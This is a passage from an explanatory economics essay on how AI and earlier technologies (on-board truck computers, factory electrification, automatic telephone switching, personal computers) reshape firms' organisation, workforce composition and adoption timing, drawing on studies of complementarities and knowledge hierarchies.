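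Cheaper information can also make people's work easier to measure, which pushes pay in the other direction. The best-known evidence comes from American trucking, where companies began to install on-board computers in the 1980s. A driver on a long trip may drive fast so that he can rest longer, but driving fast burns more fuel and wears out the truck. A company that couldn't see how he drove could have him own the truck, so that he paid for the fuel and repairs himself. The computers recorded how he drove, so the company could reward careful driving directly.

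*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) found that drivers owned a smaller share of trucks after companies adopted on-board computers, especially for long trips and specialised trailers. Company drivers with the computers also drove better than those without them. Easier measurement of driving thus led to larger firms with fewer independent drivers.

The effect depended on what the computers did. In the earlier *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), Baker and Hubbard studied whether firms carried goods in their own trucks or hired trucking companies between 1987 and 1997. Features that monitored drivers led firms to use their own trucks. Features that showed dispatchers each truck's location led firms to hire trucking companies, which have many customers and can use the information to find loads for trucks that would otherwise run empty. Hubbard estimated separately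 that the more advanced computers raised the use of a truck's capacity by 13 percent in 1997, a larger gain than in 1992, which suggests that companies took years to learn how to use them.

By analogy, AI that monitors workers would favour larger firms with more employees, and AI that matches resources with customers would favour specialist suppliers. But a truck computer measures fairly simple things, such as speed, and people agree on what careful driving is, whereas there is no agreed standard for scoring a loan officer's judgment.

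The theory is also unclear about how AI will affect what firms own. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a finding that airlines more often own their regional partners when bad weather disrupts the schedule, because the partners then have to make many decisions that no contract covers. Their algebra implies that firms gain more from owning a supplier when better prediction increases the number of cases that need judgment, but they state the opposite in their summary of the argument.

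### People adapt to the algorithm

Models often learn from data about people who have reasons to change their behaviour once the model is in use. Prat notes that fraudsters will alter the information they give to a bank, and that an industry already advises applicants on what universities look for. A change in admissions practice will therefore change what students do at school.

In the bank example, the flagged payments contain three quarters of all fraud. If half of those fraudsters learn to look like ordinary customers, the fraud rate falls from 15 to about 8 percent among flagged payments and rises from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent among unflagged ones. Knowing the cost of a wrong refusal is then worth only about $2.70 per flagged payment. Testing the model on old data would not reveal this loss.

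Prat concludes that the bank has to judge how people will respond to a new model before it has any data on their response. It needs a theory of what fraudsters want and what they can change. Cheaper prediction therefore creates a new task that requires judgment, although frequently retraining the model would reduce the damage.

### Whose knowledge becomes scarce?

Experts are valuable both for their judgment and because they can solve problems that others can't. Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies explains how firms use experts, and Ide and Talamàs (2025) added AI to that model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*.

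In the model, each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve alone. A worker with knowledge 0.6 finishes 60 percent of her jobs by herself. In a firm, she can take the problems she can't solve to an expert, but each question takes up some of the expert's time. If a question takes half as long as a job, five such workers fill one expert's time, because they bring her two questions for every five jobs. With an expert whose knowledge is 0.9, the team finishes 4.5 jobs, while the same six people working alone would finish 3.9. Firms gain by keeping experts away from routine work, a practice known as management by exception.

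Ide and Talamàs then let firms rent AI agents that all have the same knowledge. They assume computing power is so abundant that some agents always work alone, so renting an agent costs exactly what it would produce by itself. The effects depend on how much the agents know and on whether they are autonomous (able to do jobs themselves) or can only answer people's questions.

The table gives incomes in the model if people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. Without AI, people with knowledge above about 0.76 are experts. The basic AI has knowledge of 0.425, like a worker, and the advanced AI has 0.85, like an expert.

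| | Income of the least knowledgeable person | Income of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI that does jobs itself | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI that only gives advice | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI that does jobs itself | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that only gives advice | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic AI that does jobs itself competes with workers. The best experts switch to leading teams of AI agents, the most knowledgeable workers become experts, and the remaining workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. Advanced AI that does jobs itself also answers workers' questions, so the least knowledgeable workers get better help at a low price, and the weakest experts go back to routine work. In both cases, a person who knows exactly as much as the AI loses income.

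If the AI can only give advice, it doesn't compete with people for routine jobs. It is also free in the model, because the spare computing power has no other use. The least knowledgeable people gain most, but an advanced AI takes business from human experts. Total output is lower than with autonomous agents, since some computing power stands idle.

The best expert earns 2.00 with either kind of autonomous AI. She can lead more agents if they can solve more problems, because each needs her help less often, but she earns less from each because it costs more to rent. These effects cancel exactly, so her income depends only on how much of her time it takes to help with a problem. This result doesn't hold if the AI can solve every problem, in which case the most knowledgeable people lose.

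These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is always more work than people and agents can do, so nobody becomes unemployed. In an extension with so much computing power that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The model also ranks people and machines on a single scale, whereas real AI systems solve some very hard problems and fail at some easy ones. Its experts only solve problems and don't set goals or answer for mistakes, so the model can't show who should have authority over a decision.

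Ide and Talamàs cite some anecdotal support. In a 2022 survey, merger lawyers reported that AI had taken over document review, leaving junior lawyers more time for clients and legal analysis. A study of investment banks found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners once AI did work the analysts used to do. Both findings fit the case of basic AI that does jobs itself. The same AI could be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where people with less knowledge work as experts.

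### What has happened to firms' workforces

The most detailed evidence on firms' structure comes from before ChatGPT. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) covers US public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. It uses a database of résumés that covered 63 percent of US full-time employment by 2018, and measures a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. It examines whether firms whose share grew more also changed in other ways.

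Firms that invested more in AI developed flatter hierarchies and better-educated workforces. If one firm's share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its share of junior employees rose by 1.6 percentage points more, while its shares of middle and senior managers each fell by about 0.8 points relative to the other firm's. The junior difference is large, since the average firm's junior share rose by only 0.18 points over the eight years. With the same gap in AI staff growth, the share of employees without a college education fell by about 7 points, and the share with a bachelor's or associate degree rose by 3.7. Excluding the AI specialists barely changed the education results.

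Something else might have led firms both to hire AI staff and to become flatter and better educated. To test this, Babina and colleagues used the fact that firms already employing many graduates of universities strong in AI research found it easier to hire AI specialists. These firms also developed flatter hierarchies and more educated workforces, which makes it more likely that AI was the cause. However, this evidence applies to firms that built AI with their own specialists, and most firms now rent it.

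Studies disagree about how generative AI affects employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms and found that junior employment fell sharply after firms began advertising for people to bring generative AI into their work. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found more mixed results in the payments of 21,559 US firms on the finance platform Ramp, which employs two of the three researchers.

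One study compared firms that had begun to pay for AI with firms that began later. Among the third of adopters that spent most per employee, about $34 a month, the share of entry-level staff rose by 1.15 percentage points over the next two years and the share of managers fell by 1.5. Among the other adopters, which spent less than $3 per employee a month, the entry-level share fell by 0.5 points and the share of managers rose by 0.7. The firms chose how much to spend, so the difference may reflect the kind of firm that spends heavily. Growing firms, for example, may hire more beginners whether or not they use AI.

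The studies may disagree partly because they define junior workers differently. The junior group in Babina and colleagues' study includes experienced staff who don't manage anyone, so it can grow even while a firm hires fewer graduates. The type of AI may matter too. Ide and Talamàs's model would explain a fall in junior jobs if firms use generative AI as a basic worker that does jobs itself. But the heaviest spenders in the Ramp data, who were more likely to buy coding agents, employed a larger share of beginners, the opposite of what we would expect from that explanation.

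### Flatter firms or more central control?

In theory, technology can move decisions either down or up in a firm. When workers can find answers themselves more easily, they solve more problems and need fewer managers. When they can ask someone else more easily, they refer more problems upward, and a few experts make more of the decisions. Babina and colleagues cite earlier research finding that information technology gave workers more autonomy and communication technology gave them less. They see AI as mainly an information technology, which fits their finding that firms became flatter.

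In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI's effect on firm size and decentralisation depends on how advanced the AI is. An earlier version of their paper (2024) measures decentralisation by how much work one expert can supervise, since she can supervise more only if workers solve more problems alone. Basic AI that does jobs itself makes the largest firms smaller and less decentralised, because the best workers leave to become experts. Advanced AI makes them larger and more decentralised, because former experts join the workers and ask few questions.

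In the model, a decision has a right answer, but many decisions depend on what someone wants. AI can strengthen central control over these decisions, because a firm that has worked out what each outcome is worth can write those values into software and apply them everywhere. Chatterji and colleagues add that AI could take over some executive decisions, which earlier digital technologies left to people.

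A firm can become flatter and more centralised at the same time. The bank's head office could have the software approve every payment with less than a 3 percent risk of fraud and refuse every payment above 24 percent, since the best action in those ranges doesn't depend on the cost of a wrong refusal. That would remove many decisions from clerks and their supervisors. Between 3 and 24 percent, the best decision depends on how the customer would react to a refusal. If a wrong refusal costs the bank the same for every customer, head office can study that cost once and set a single cut-off. If the cost varies and only the staff who deal with the customers know it, the bank does better to leave those payments to the staff, and to pay them for more than the number of frauds they stop.

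## Why does it rarely pay to change one thing at a time?

A bank that buys a better fraud model may also have to change who decides on doubtful payments and how it rewards those people. Any one of these changes can be worth little, or lose money, without the others. In the earlier example, the study of customers was worth nothing until the bank had a model that flagged payments.

### Changes that need each other

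Golf clubs and balls are complements because people buy more balls when clubs get cheaper. In *Complementarities and Systems*, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) use a broader definition, which they credit to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Activities are complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of the others. This definition doesn't depend on prices, so it also covers choices such as who may approve a loan.

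Suppose a firm can keep its old technology or buy AI, and keep its old organisation or adopt a new one. The table shows its yearly earnings before it pays for the AI.

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 100 | 85 |
| AI | 120 | 160 |

AI adds 20 in the old organisation and 75 in the new one, a difference of 55. Reorganising loses 15 with the old technology and gains 40 with AI, also a difference of 55. The two differences are always equal, so if AI makes reorganising more valuable, reorganising makes AI more valuable by the same amount.

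Mathematicians call earnings with this property supermodular. If F(t, o) is what the firm earns, with t = 1 for AI, o = 1 for the new organisation and 0 for the old version of each, the condition is

F(1,1) − F(0,1) ≥ F(1,0) − F(0,0)

which here means that 160 − 85 is at least 120 − 100. With more than two choices, it is enough to check every pair while the other choices stay the same. Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott began to develop the theory in the 1960s. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used this kind of mathematics to explain why factories that gave up mass production for flexible production of many goods also took up new equipment and new forms of organisation. The method doesn't need smooth curves or small adjustments, which suits decisions that a firm can't make by halves.

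Now suppose the AI costs 30 a year. The firm earns 100 if it does nothing, 90 if it only buys AI, 85 if it only reorganises and 130 if it does both. A manager who tests the changes one at a time would reject both. Milgrom and Roberts use this argument to explain why Western firms often gained little from copying single features of Japanese companies. They add that a firm can rarely change everything at once, so its results may get worse during the change and its managers may abandon a plan that would have worked.

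The problem is harder to solve when different people make the two decisions. If a technology manager buys the AI and an operations manager arranges the work, each sees a loss from acting alone. *The Matrix of Change*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on the same theory to argue that firms sometimes can't introduce a complex new system if every department decides for itself. It describes a manufacturer that was moving to computerised production, which involved dozens of complementary practices. The firm failed several times when it introduced only some of them. When the new system finally worked, the firm painted the factory windows black so that competitors couldn't see in.

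### A smooth fall in price and a sudden response

With both changes, the firm in the table earns 160 minus the price of AI, which beats the original 100 once the price is below 60. If reorganising costs 200 and the firm's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, reorganising adds 20 to its annual costs, so the price must be below 40. A firm that refuses to reorganise does not gain from adopting AI until the price is below 20.

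Suppose the price of AI starts at 100 and falls by 40 percent a year, roughly the rate in Zhu's quality-adjusted index. The firm that is willing to pay for reorganising does nothing for 21 months, then buys AI and reorganises at the same time. The firm that considers AI alone waits more than three years to buy it. An economist who estimated the elasticity of substitution from the first 18 months would conclude that firms don't respond to the price of AI. Milgrom and Roberts show that, in general, a firm responds more to a change when it can also adjust its complementary choices. This is another reason to treat estimates based on short periods or unchanged organisations as too low.

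Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call using AI for one task in an unchanged process a point solution, and redesigning the whole process around AI a system solution. Factory owners faced a similar choice between replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and rebuilding the factory. In the example, the point solution earns 120 minus the price of AI, and the system solution earns 160 minus both that price and the yearly cost of reorganising.

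The price of AI doesn't affect the firm's choice between these two, because it pays for AI in both. Once it uses AI, reorganising adds 40 a year whether AI costs 19 or nothing. If reorganising costs 500, or 50 a year, the firm buys AI when the price falls below 20 and then stays with the point solution, however cheap AI becomes. It would reorganise only if AI got better or reorganising got cheaper. This result holds exactly only because the firm buys a fixed amount of AI. A firm that used more AI as the price fell would probably also gain more from reorganising.

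An industry can respond gradually even if each firm changes all at once. Suppose many firms face the payoffs in the table, but their yearly costs of reorganising are spread evenly between 0 and 40. The first firm switches when the price reaches 60 and the last when it reaches 20. If the price falls 40 percent a year, the whole process takes a little over two years, and the share of firms with AI rises steadily throughout. A smooth adoption curve therefore doesn't show that individual firms change in small steps.

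All this assumes that one firm's earnings don't depend on what its rivals do. Bache and Laugesen (2013) show in *Complementary Activities, Heterogeneous Firms, and Industry Structure* that the results for a single firm need not hold once competition changes prices. When complementary activities become more attractive, the industry shifts towards firms that do more of them. An individual firm may still do less of all of them, and every firm may even cut back on one activity. The industry can shift towards that activity anyway because the set of firms can change, for example if those that do least of it close.

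### When a good forecast upsets other departments

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2020), in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level*, give one reason AI may add little in an old organisation. A firm that acts on predictions changes its decisions more often, so people who planned around the usual decision are wrong more often.

A bakery can illustrate their model. Each day the production manager chooses a mix of bread and cakes. The bakery earns 100 if the mix suits that day's demand, and the usual mix does so on 70 percent of days. Four other departments (buying, staffing, delivery and the shops) make their own plans, and each earns the bakery another 30 if its plan fits the mix. Each expects the usual mix and finds a plan that fits it nine times out of ten.

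The bakery then buys a perfect forecast of demand. On a day when the forecast calls for a different mix, following it gains 100. But the departments have planned for the usual mix, so the bakery loses 108 on average (0.9 × 4 × 30). The manager should therefore ignore a perfect forecast. In general, she should follow the forecast only if

α > q(K − 1)γ

where α is the gain from getting her own decision right, K − 1 is the number of other decisions, γ is the gain from each one that fits, and q is the chance that its owner knows how to make it fit.

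This condition doesn't depend on how accurate the forecast is. A more accurate forecast identifies more of the days that need a different mix, but each change still loses 8. The condition does depend on the skill of the other departments, and the more skilled they are, the less worthwhile it is to follow the forecast. If they could fit their plans to the usual mix only half the time, a change would cost 60 and the manager should follow the forecast. Prediction and judgment are therefore substitutes in this model, although they were mostly complements in the earlier examples of the bank and the doctor. The difference is that the forecast here is about one decision and the judgment is about others.

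The bakery can solve the problem in two ways. It can adopt what economists call a modular design, making its departments depend less on one another, for example by switching to frozen dough that keeps for weeks. Suppose this lowers γ from 30 to 20. Or it can tell the departments about each change of mix. Suppose each message costs 5 and one in ten goes wrong. The table shows average daily earnings.

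| | Manager ignores the forecast | Manager follows the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Close links, no messages | 178 | 176 |
| Loose links, no messages | 142 | 150 |
| Close links, with messages | 178 | 199 |

Loosening the links between departments makes the forecast worth following, but the bakery then earns less than it did before it had a forecast, because its departments used to gain a lot from fitting together. Adopting AI therefore doesn't guarantee a gain. Messages raise earnings by 23 when the manager follows the forecast and add nothing when she ignores it, so the forecast and the messages are complements, as are AI and the new organisation.

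Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) conclude in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change*, the published version of the model, that making decisions less dependent on one another can make AI easier to adopt but sacrifices the gains from working together. They also find that if a firm can coordinate its decisions, AI becomes more attractive when those decisions depend more on one another. How well the coordination works matters. In the 2020 draft, where messages could go wrong, closer links between decisions still made following the forecast somewhat less attractive, as they do in the bakery.

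The 2020 draft starts from an argument by the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan that firms will adopt AI first where a mistake does little harm and the task is easy to separate from the rest of the business. His main example is Amazon's recommendation engine, a point solution that changes which products a customer sees but not the route from order to delivery. A customer can ignore a bad suggestion without harm.

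Agrawal and his co-authors find that this argument holds for many predictions but not all. Suppose the bakery can forecast that tomorrow will be unusual but often confuses a heatwave with a football crowd. Baking for the wrong one is worse than baking the usual mix. A forecast that distinguishes the two is worth most where such mistakes are expensive, and it also helps the other departments plan for the right kind of day. In the model, such improvements favour firms with high stakes and closely linked decisions. They again use Amazon as an example. If it could predict very accurately what a customer doesn't want, it could ship goods before anyone ordered them and collect the few the customer rejected. Recommendations, warehouses and returns would then have to work as one system.

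### What happened in firms that changed only one thing

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, tested whether more computers, a reorganised workplace, and new products and services complement one another. They found evidence that all three do, both in what firms chose to buy and in how productive the firms were.

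Their data cover about 400 large US firms. In a survey in 1995 and 1996, human resource managers reported how skilled their firm's workers were, how much they worked in teams and how much control they had over the pace and method of their work. The researchers matched the answers to records of each firm's computers from 1987 to 1994. In a first analysis, they divided firms into those above and below the median on each measure and compared their output, adjusting for labour, capital, industry and year. For each pair of measures, the table shows how much more or less firms produced than firms that were low on both.

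| Pair of practices | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many computers, skilled staff | −3.2% | −2.9% | +4.2% |
| Skilled staff, decentralised work | −5.2% | −4.8% | +3.7% |
| Many computers, decentralised work | +0.2% | +0.4% | +6.6% |

Having both practices in a pair was worth more than the sum of having each alone, by about 10 percentage points for the first pair, 14 for the second and 6 for the third. Firms with neither practice did fairly well, with an old-fashioned arrangement whose parts fitted together, like the firm earning 100 in the example. Firms tended to avoid the mismatches. For example, more than twice as many observations combined many computers with skilled staff as with less skilled staff.

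Several of these numbers are imprecise. For computers and skilled staff, neither loss from having only one is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 95 percent level. The losses for skilled staff and decentralised work are clearer. The survey recorded staff skills and decentralisation only once, at the end of the period, so a firm that decentralised in 1994 counts as already decentralised in 1987.

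Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012), in *Three-Way Complementarities*, studied a narrower set of practices: human capital management software, which keeps a firm's records on its staff; HR analytics, which uses such records to see who performs well; and performance pay, which rewards those who do. Paying for performance works badly if the firm can't measure performance, and measuring it achieves less if the firm doesn't act on the results. The study combined 11 years of data on software adoption with a survey of 189 firms. Firms that already had performance pay and analytics were the most likely to adopt the software, and the software was associated with a large rise in productivity only when firms used it with the other two practices.

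In *Complementary HR and HCM Practices Drive Productivity Better*, Aral reports a productivity gain of 6 percent for adopting the software and 16 percent for adopting it together with performance pay and analytics. These two numbers can't prove that the practices are complementary, because performance pay and analytics might have added 10 percent even without the software. The full comparison provides stronger evidence, since adopting all three practices raised productivity disproportionately more than adopting any two.

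The timing also supports the findings. Firms often bought the software years before they switched it on, and productivity rose when they began using it rather than when they bought it. This makes it unlikely that success led firms to buy the software, but a firm may have improved other things when it switched the software on.

*Change and complementarities in the new competitive landscape* (2008), a European panel study covering 1992 to 1996, also links the full set of organisational innovations to high performance, though few of the firms had made all the changes. It finds little benefit from piecemeal changes other than information technology, which did help by itself. This exception matters for AI because a technology that improves performance by itself will spread even among firms that never reorganise.

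Whether prediction is profitable also depends on how a factory works. Some factories make goods to stock, forecasting demand and keeping inventory. Others make goods to order, holding little inventory and reacting quickly to customers' orders. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1988 that profits are convex in the share of the market a firm supplies from stock, so an even mix of the two earns no more than the average of the extremes. Firms therefore tend to choose one or the other and fit their equipment and management to it.

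Manufacturers of both types have bought predictive analytics, software that uses data to forecast things like demand. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports early losses among plants that adopted AI, and summarises earlier research showing that predictive analytics didn't raise productivity everywhere. A 2021 study of US plants by Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran found that the gains depended on a plant making few products in large volumes. Other research found larger gains in firms that paid close attention to information from customers and suppliers. A plant that makes many products to order may therefore gain nothing from software that helps a high-volume plant.

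### Why adoption patterns can mislead

Firms should tend to adopt two practices together if the practices are complements, but they may also do so for other reasons, such as good management. Suppose half of 100 firms are well run. A well-run firm has a four-in-five chance of buying AI and, separately, a four-in-five chance of training its staff. For a badly run firm, each chance is one in five. On average, 34 firms will do both, 34 will do neither and 32 will do exactly one. If management made no difference and every firm had a one-in-two chance of each, 50 would do exactly one. AI and training therefore look like complements in this example, although neither affects the value of the other.

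The opposite problem arises when practices really are complements. *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (Klein, 2007) describes a paper by economists Susan Athey and Scott Stern on how hard it is to estimate the effect of a single practice when firms adopt practices in clusters. If every manager chose perfectly, no firm would have AI without the reorganisation that goes with it, so nobody could observe how badly such a firm would do.

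*Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) is the usual reference for a different approach, which compares the performance of firms with different combinations of practices. This approach would have given the right answer for the 100 firms. Suppose good management adds 20 to a firm's earnings and each practice adds 5, whatever else the firm does. Compared with a badly run firm that has neither practice, firms with neither earn about 1 more on average, firms with exactly one earn 15 more, and firms with both earn about 29 more. The average for firms with one practice is halfway between the other two averages, as it should be if the practices are independent.

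In Bresnahan and his colleagues' data, firms with only one practice of a pair performed far below the midpoint between firms with neither and firms with both. For two of the three pairs, they did worse than firms with neither. Good management alone can't explain that pattern, but a more specific hidden cause could. For example, firms in trouble may buy computers as a quick remedy and leave their staff untrained. The mismatch would then seem to have hurt their performance, when they were already doing badly. The comparison relies on firms that chose an unusual combination, possibly for reasons that also affected their performance.

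A convincing test therefore needs all four combinations, and which one a firm gets must not depend on its own prospects. The cleanest design would randomly assign firms to four groups: AI only, redesigned work only, both, and neither. If AI raised output by 2 percent in an unchanged firm and by 10 percent in a redesigned one, the 8-percentage-point difference would directly measure the complementarity.

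Such an experiment needs many firms. With four equal groups, the estimate of the complementarity is twice as uncertain as the estimate of AI's average effect, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many firms. The experiment also has to last long enough for the redesign to work, since a firm may do worse halfway through. Testing more practices is harder still, because ten yes-or-no changes have 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of firms in either the computer study or the HR study. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the empirical research on complementary practices, nevertheless calls for studies of many elements at once, because a few selected ones capture an organisation poorly.

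Some recent writing on AI assumes complementarity instead of testing it. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity. Their model multiplies the contribution of a firm's AI experts by two numbers between 0 and 1. One represents how well the firm's hierarchy puts the experts' work to use, and the other how well its incentives encourage people to use AI properly. If both are 0.5, the firm gets a quarter of the possible benefit. Raising either to 1 gives it half, and raising both gives it all. The two improvements are complements because the model multiplies the numbers, so it can't be evidence that they are complements in real firms.

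Experiments that give workers AI tools usually don't measure the effect of changing the tool alone. Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they tend to study narrow, well-defined tasks, prompt people to use the tool and often provide training with it. If everyone who gets the tool also gets the training, the experiment measures their combined effect. It can't show how much the tool would have done without the training, as in a firm that buys AI subscriptions for its staff and changes nothing else.

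## Why have such changes taken years or decades?

A firm that knows which changes belong together still has to make them, and with earlier technologies this took a long time. American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The telephone company AT&T replaced its last local operators in 1978, 89 years after the invention of a machine that could do their main job.

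### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines in a factory. It turned iron or steel line shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working. When the engine or a shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

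At first, manufacturers who bought electric motors put them where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. From the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement engineers called group drive. They could then switch off one group while the others worked, and build workshops in places that a single system of shafts couldn't easily reach. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

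Unit drive, which put a motor on each machine, brought larger gains. Manufacturers could place machines in the order that work moved through the factory, so workers spent less time carrying materials. Without belts overhead, cranes could lift heavy pieces anywhere in the plant, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. David and Wright (2003) add in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that walls no longer had to support the shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from firms that had chosen to convert, so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained.

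| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In Devine's figures, electricity's share of factory power more than doubled in the ten years to 1919, but output per hour rose by only 12 percent. In the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half.

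Devine's explanation is that most motors drove groups of machines until the end of the First World War, and that unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s. Nobody collected figures on how factories distributed their power, so he infers these dates from engineers' debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. The economic historian Paul David came to the same view, and in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) he reports that the switch to unit drive was strongly associated with the surge in manufacturing TFP between 1919 and 1929.

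American factories electrified at a time when labour was also becoming more expensive. Manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year in the following decade. David and Wright find that growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could have been electrification or expensive labour. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans had moved to the United States each year. The war stopped this, and new laws then kept immigration low. By the 1920s, hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier, so firms had a strong reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. David and Wright think electrification and expensive labour together caused the surge. Studies cited in Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025) attribute between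 a quarter and half of that decade's manufacturing TFP growth to electrification.

Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to mills that didn't. Additional machinery and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker, which fits the idea that much of the gain came from rearranging work. Damron compares each mill with its own past, which removes lasting differences between mills, but some owners may have electrified just when business was improving.

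### Replacing the telephone operator

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T recommended automatic switching for large cities in 1917 and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) studied AT&T because most of the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. The company was huge, had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment.

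AT&T was slow to replace its operators because their work was tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators took callers' requests, timed the calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped people who couldn't reach a number. Feigenbaum and Gross call this kind of work an integral task. Before a machine could take it over, AT&T had to find other ways to bill customers, give out information and handle emergencies. Callers in large cities also asked for a number by the name of its exchange and four digits, and a dial had no names on it. AT&T printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It then had to issue new telephones and directories, teach customers to dial and persuade regulators to approve new prices. Even after AT&T had a standard procedure, converting an exchange took two to three years.

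The gain also depended on city size. A network with 45,000 customers has about a billion possible connections, and one with ten times as many customers has about a hundred times as many. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the saving from automatic switching grows at the same rate as the number of possible connections, so large cities gain far more. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data had automated at least partly, compared with 7 percent of those below the top 500.

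Some small towns and rural areas had automated much earlier. According to the Richmond Fed, about 300,000 of the country's 11 million telephone subscribers had automatic service in 1910, mostly from independent companies in these areas. These companies had trouble staffing a switchboard day and night, and a small exchange probably had fewer other arrangements to change when it automated.

In cities with up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the switch, less than the 70 to 80 percent that AT&T's engineers had expected. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Telephone companies also hired more mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

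AT&T may have been slow to automate its telephone exchanges because it was a regulated monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded investment in equipment, since the company could use the cost of equipment to justify higher prices. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how quickly competing companies would have automated.

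### Computers before and after 1995

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By David's figures, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04 percent from 1966 to 1989. David responded in 1990 by pointing to the history of electricity. He argued that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient (History News Network, *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*).

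Productivity growth improved a few years later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) report that American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016.

David attributes the delay partly to how firms used personal computers. In the 1980s these general-purpose machines replaced single-purpose equipment such as word processors. Many served mainly as mainframe terminals, which used only a fraction of their power. Staff produced more reports and better-looking documents, but the organisation of work hardly changed. As with the first electric motors, firms began with the uses that were easiest to arrange. David and Wright expected networks and the internet to change this, because firms that share data across departments have to decide who owns the data and how work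 passes between people.

A simpler explanation, which David credits to the economist Daniel Sichel, is that computers were too small a part of the economy to raise growth by much. Firms' stock of hardware grew by about 17 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, but hardware and software together added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth. As David points out, this doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed.

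### What causes the delay

Long-lived factories slow the adoption of new technology. An owner has already paid for the old factory, so replacing it makes sense only if the total cost of a new one is below the old one's running costs. Suppose an old steam factory costs $80 per unit of output to run. A new electric factory would cost $90 per unit, made up of $60 in running costs and $30 for the building and machines. Someone building from scratch would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would cost $110. The owner of the existing factory would keep it, since running it costs $10 less per unit than replacing it. If factories last forty years, only about one owner in forty rebuilds each year.

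David and Wright see this as the main reason why American factories electrified slowly before the 1920s, when an investment boom allowed firms to build new plants. The mills Damron studied also fit the explanation, since those powered by steam were more likely to electrify than those that had already invested in water power. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or single owners, which suggests that some owners couldn't raise the money.

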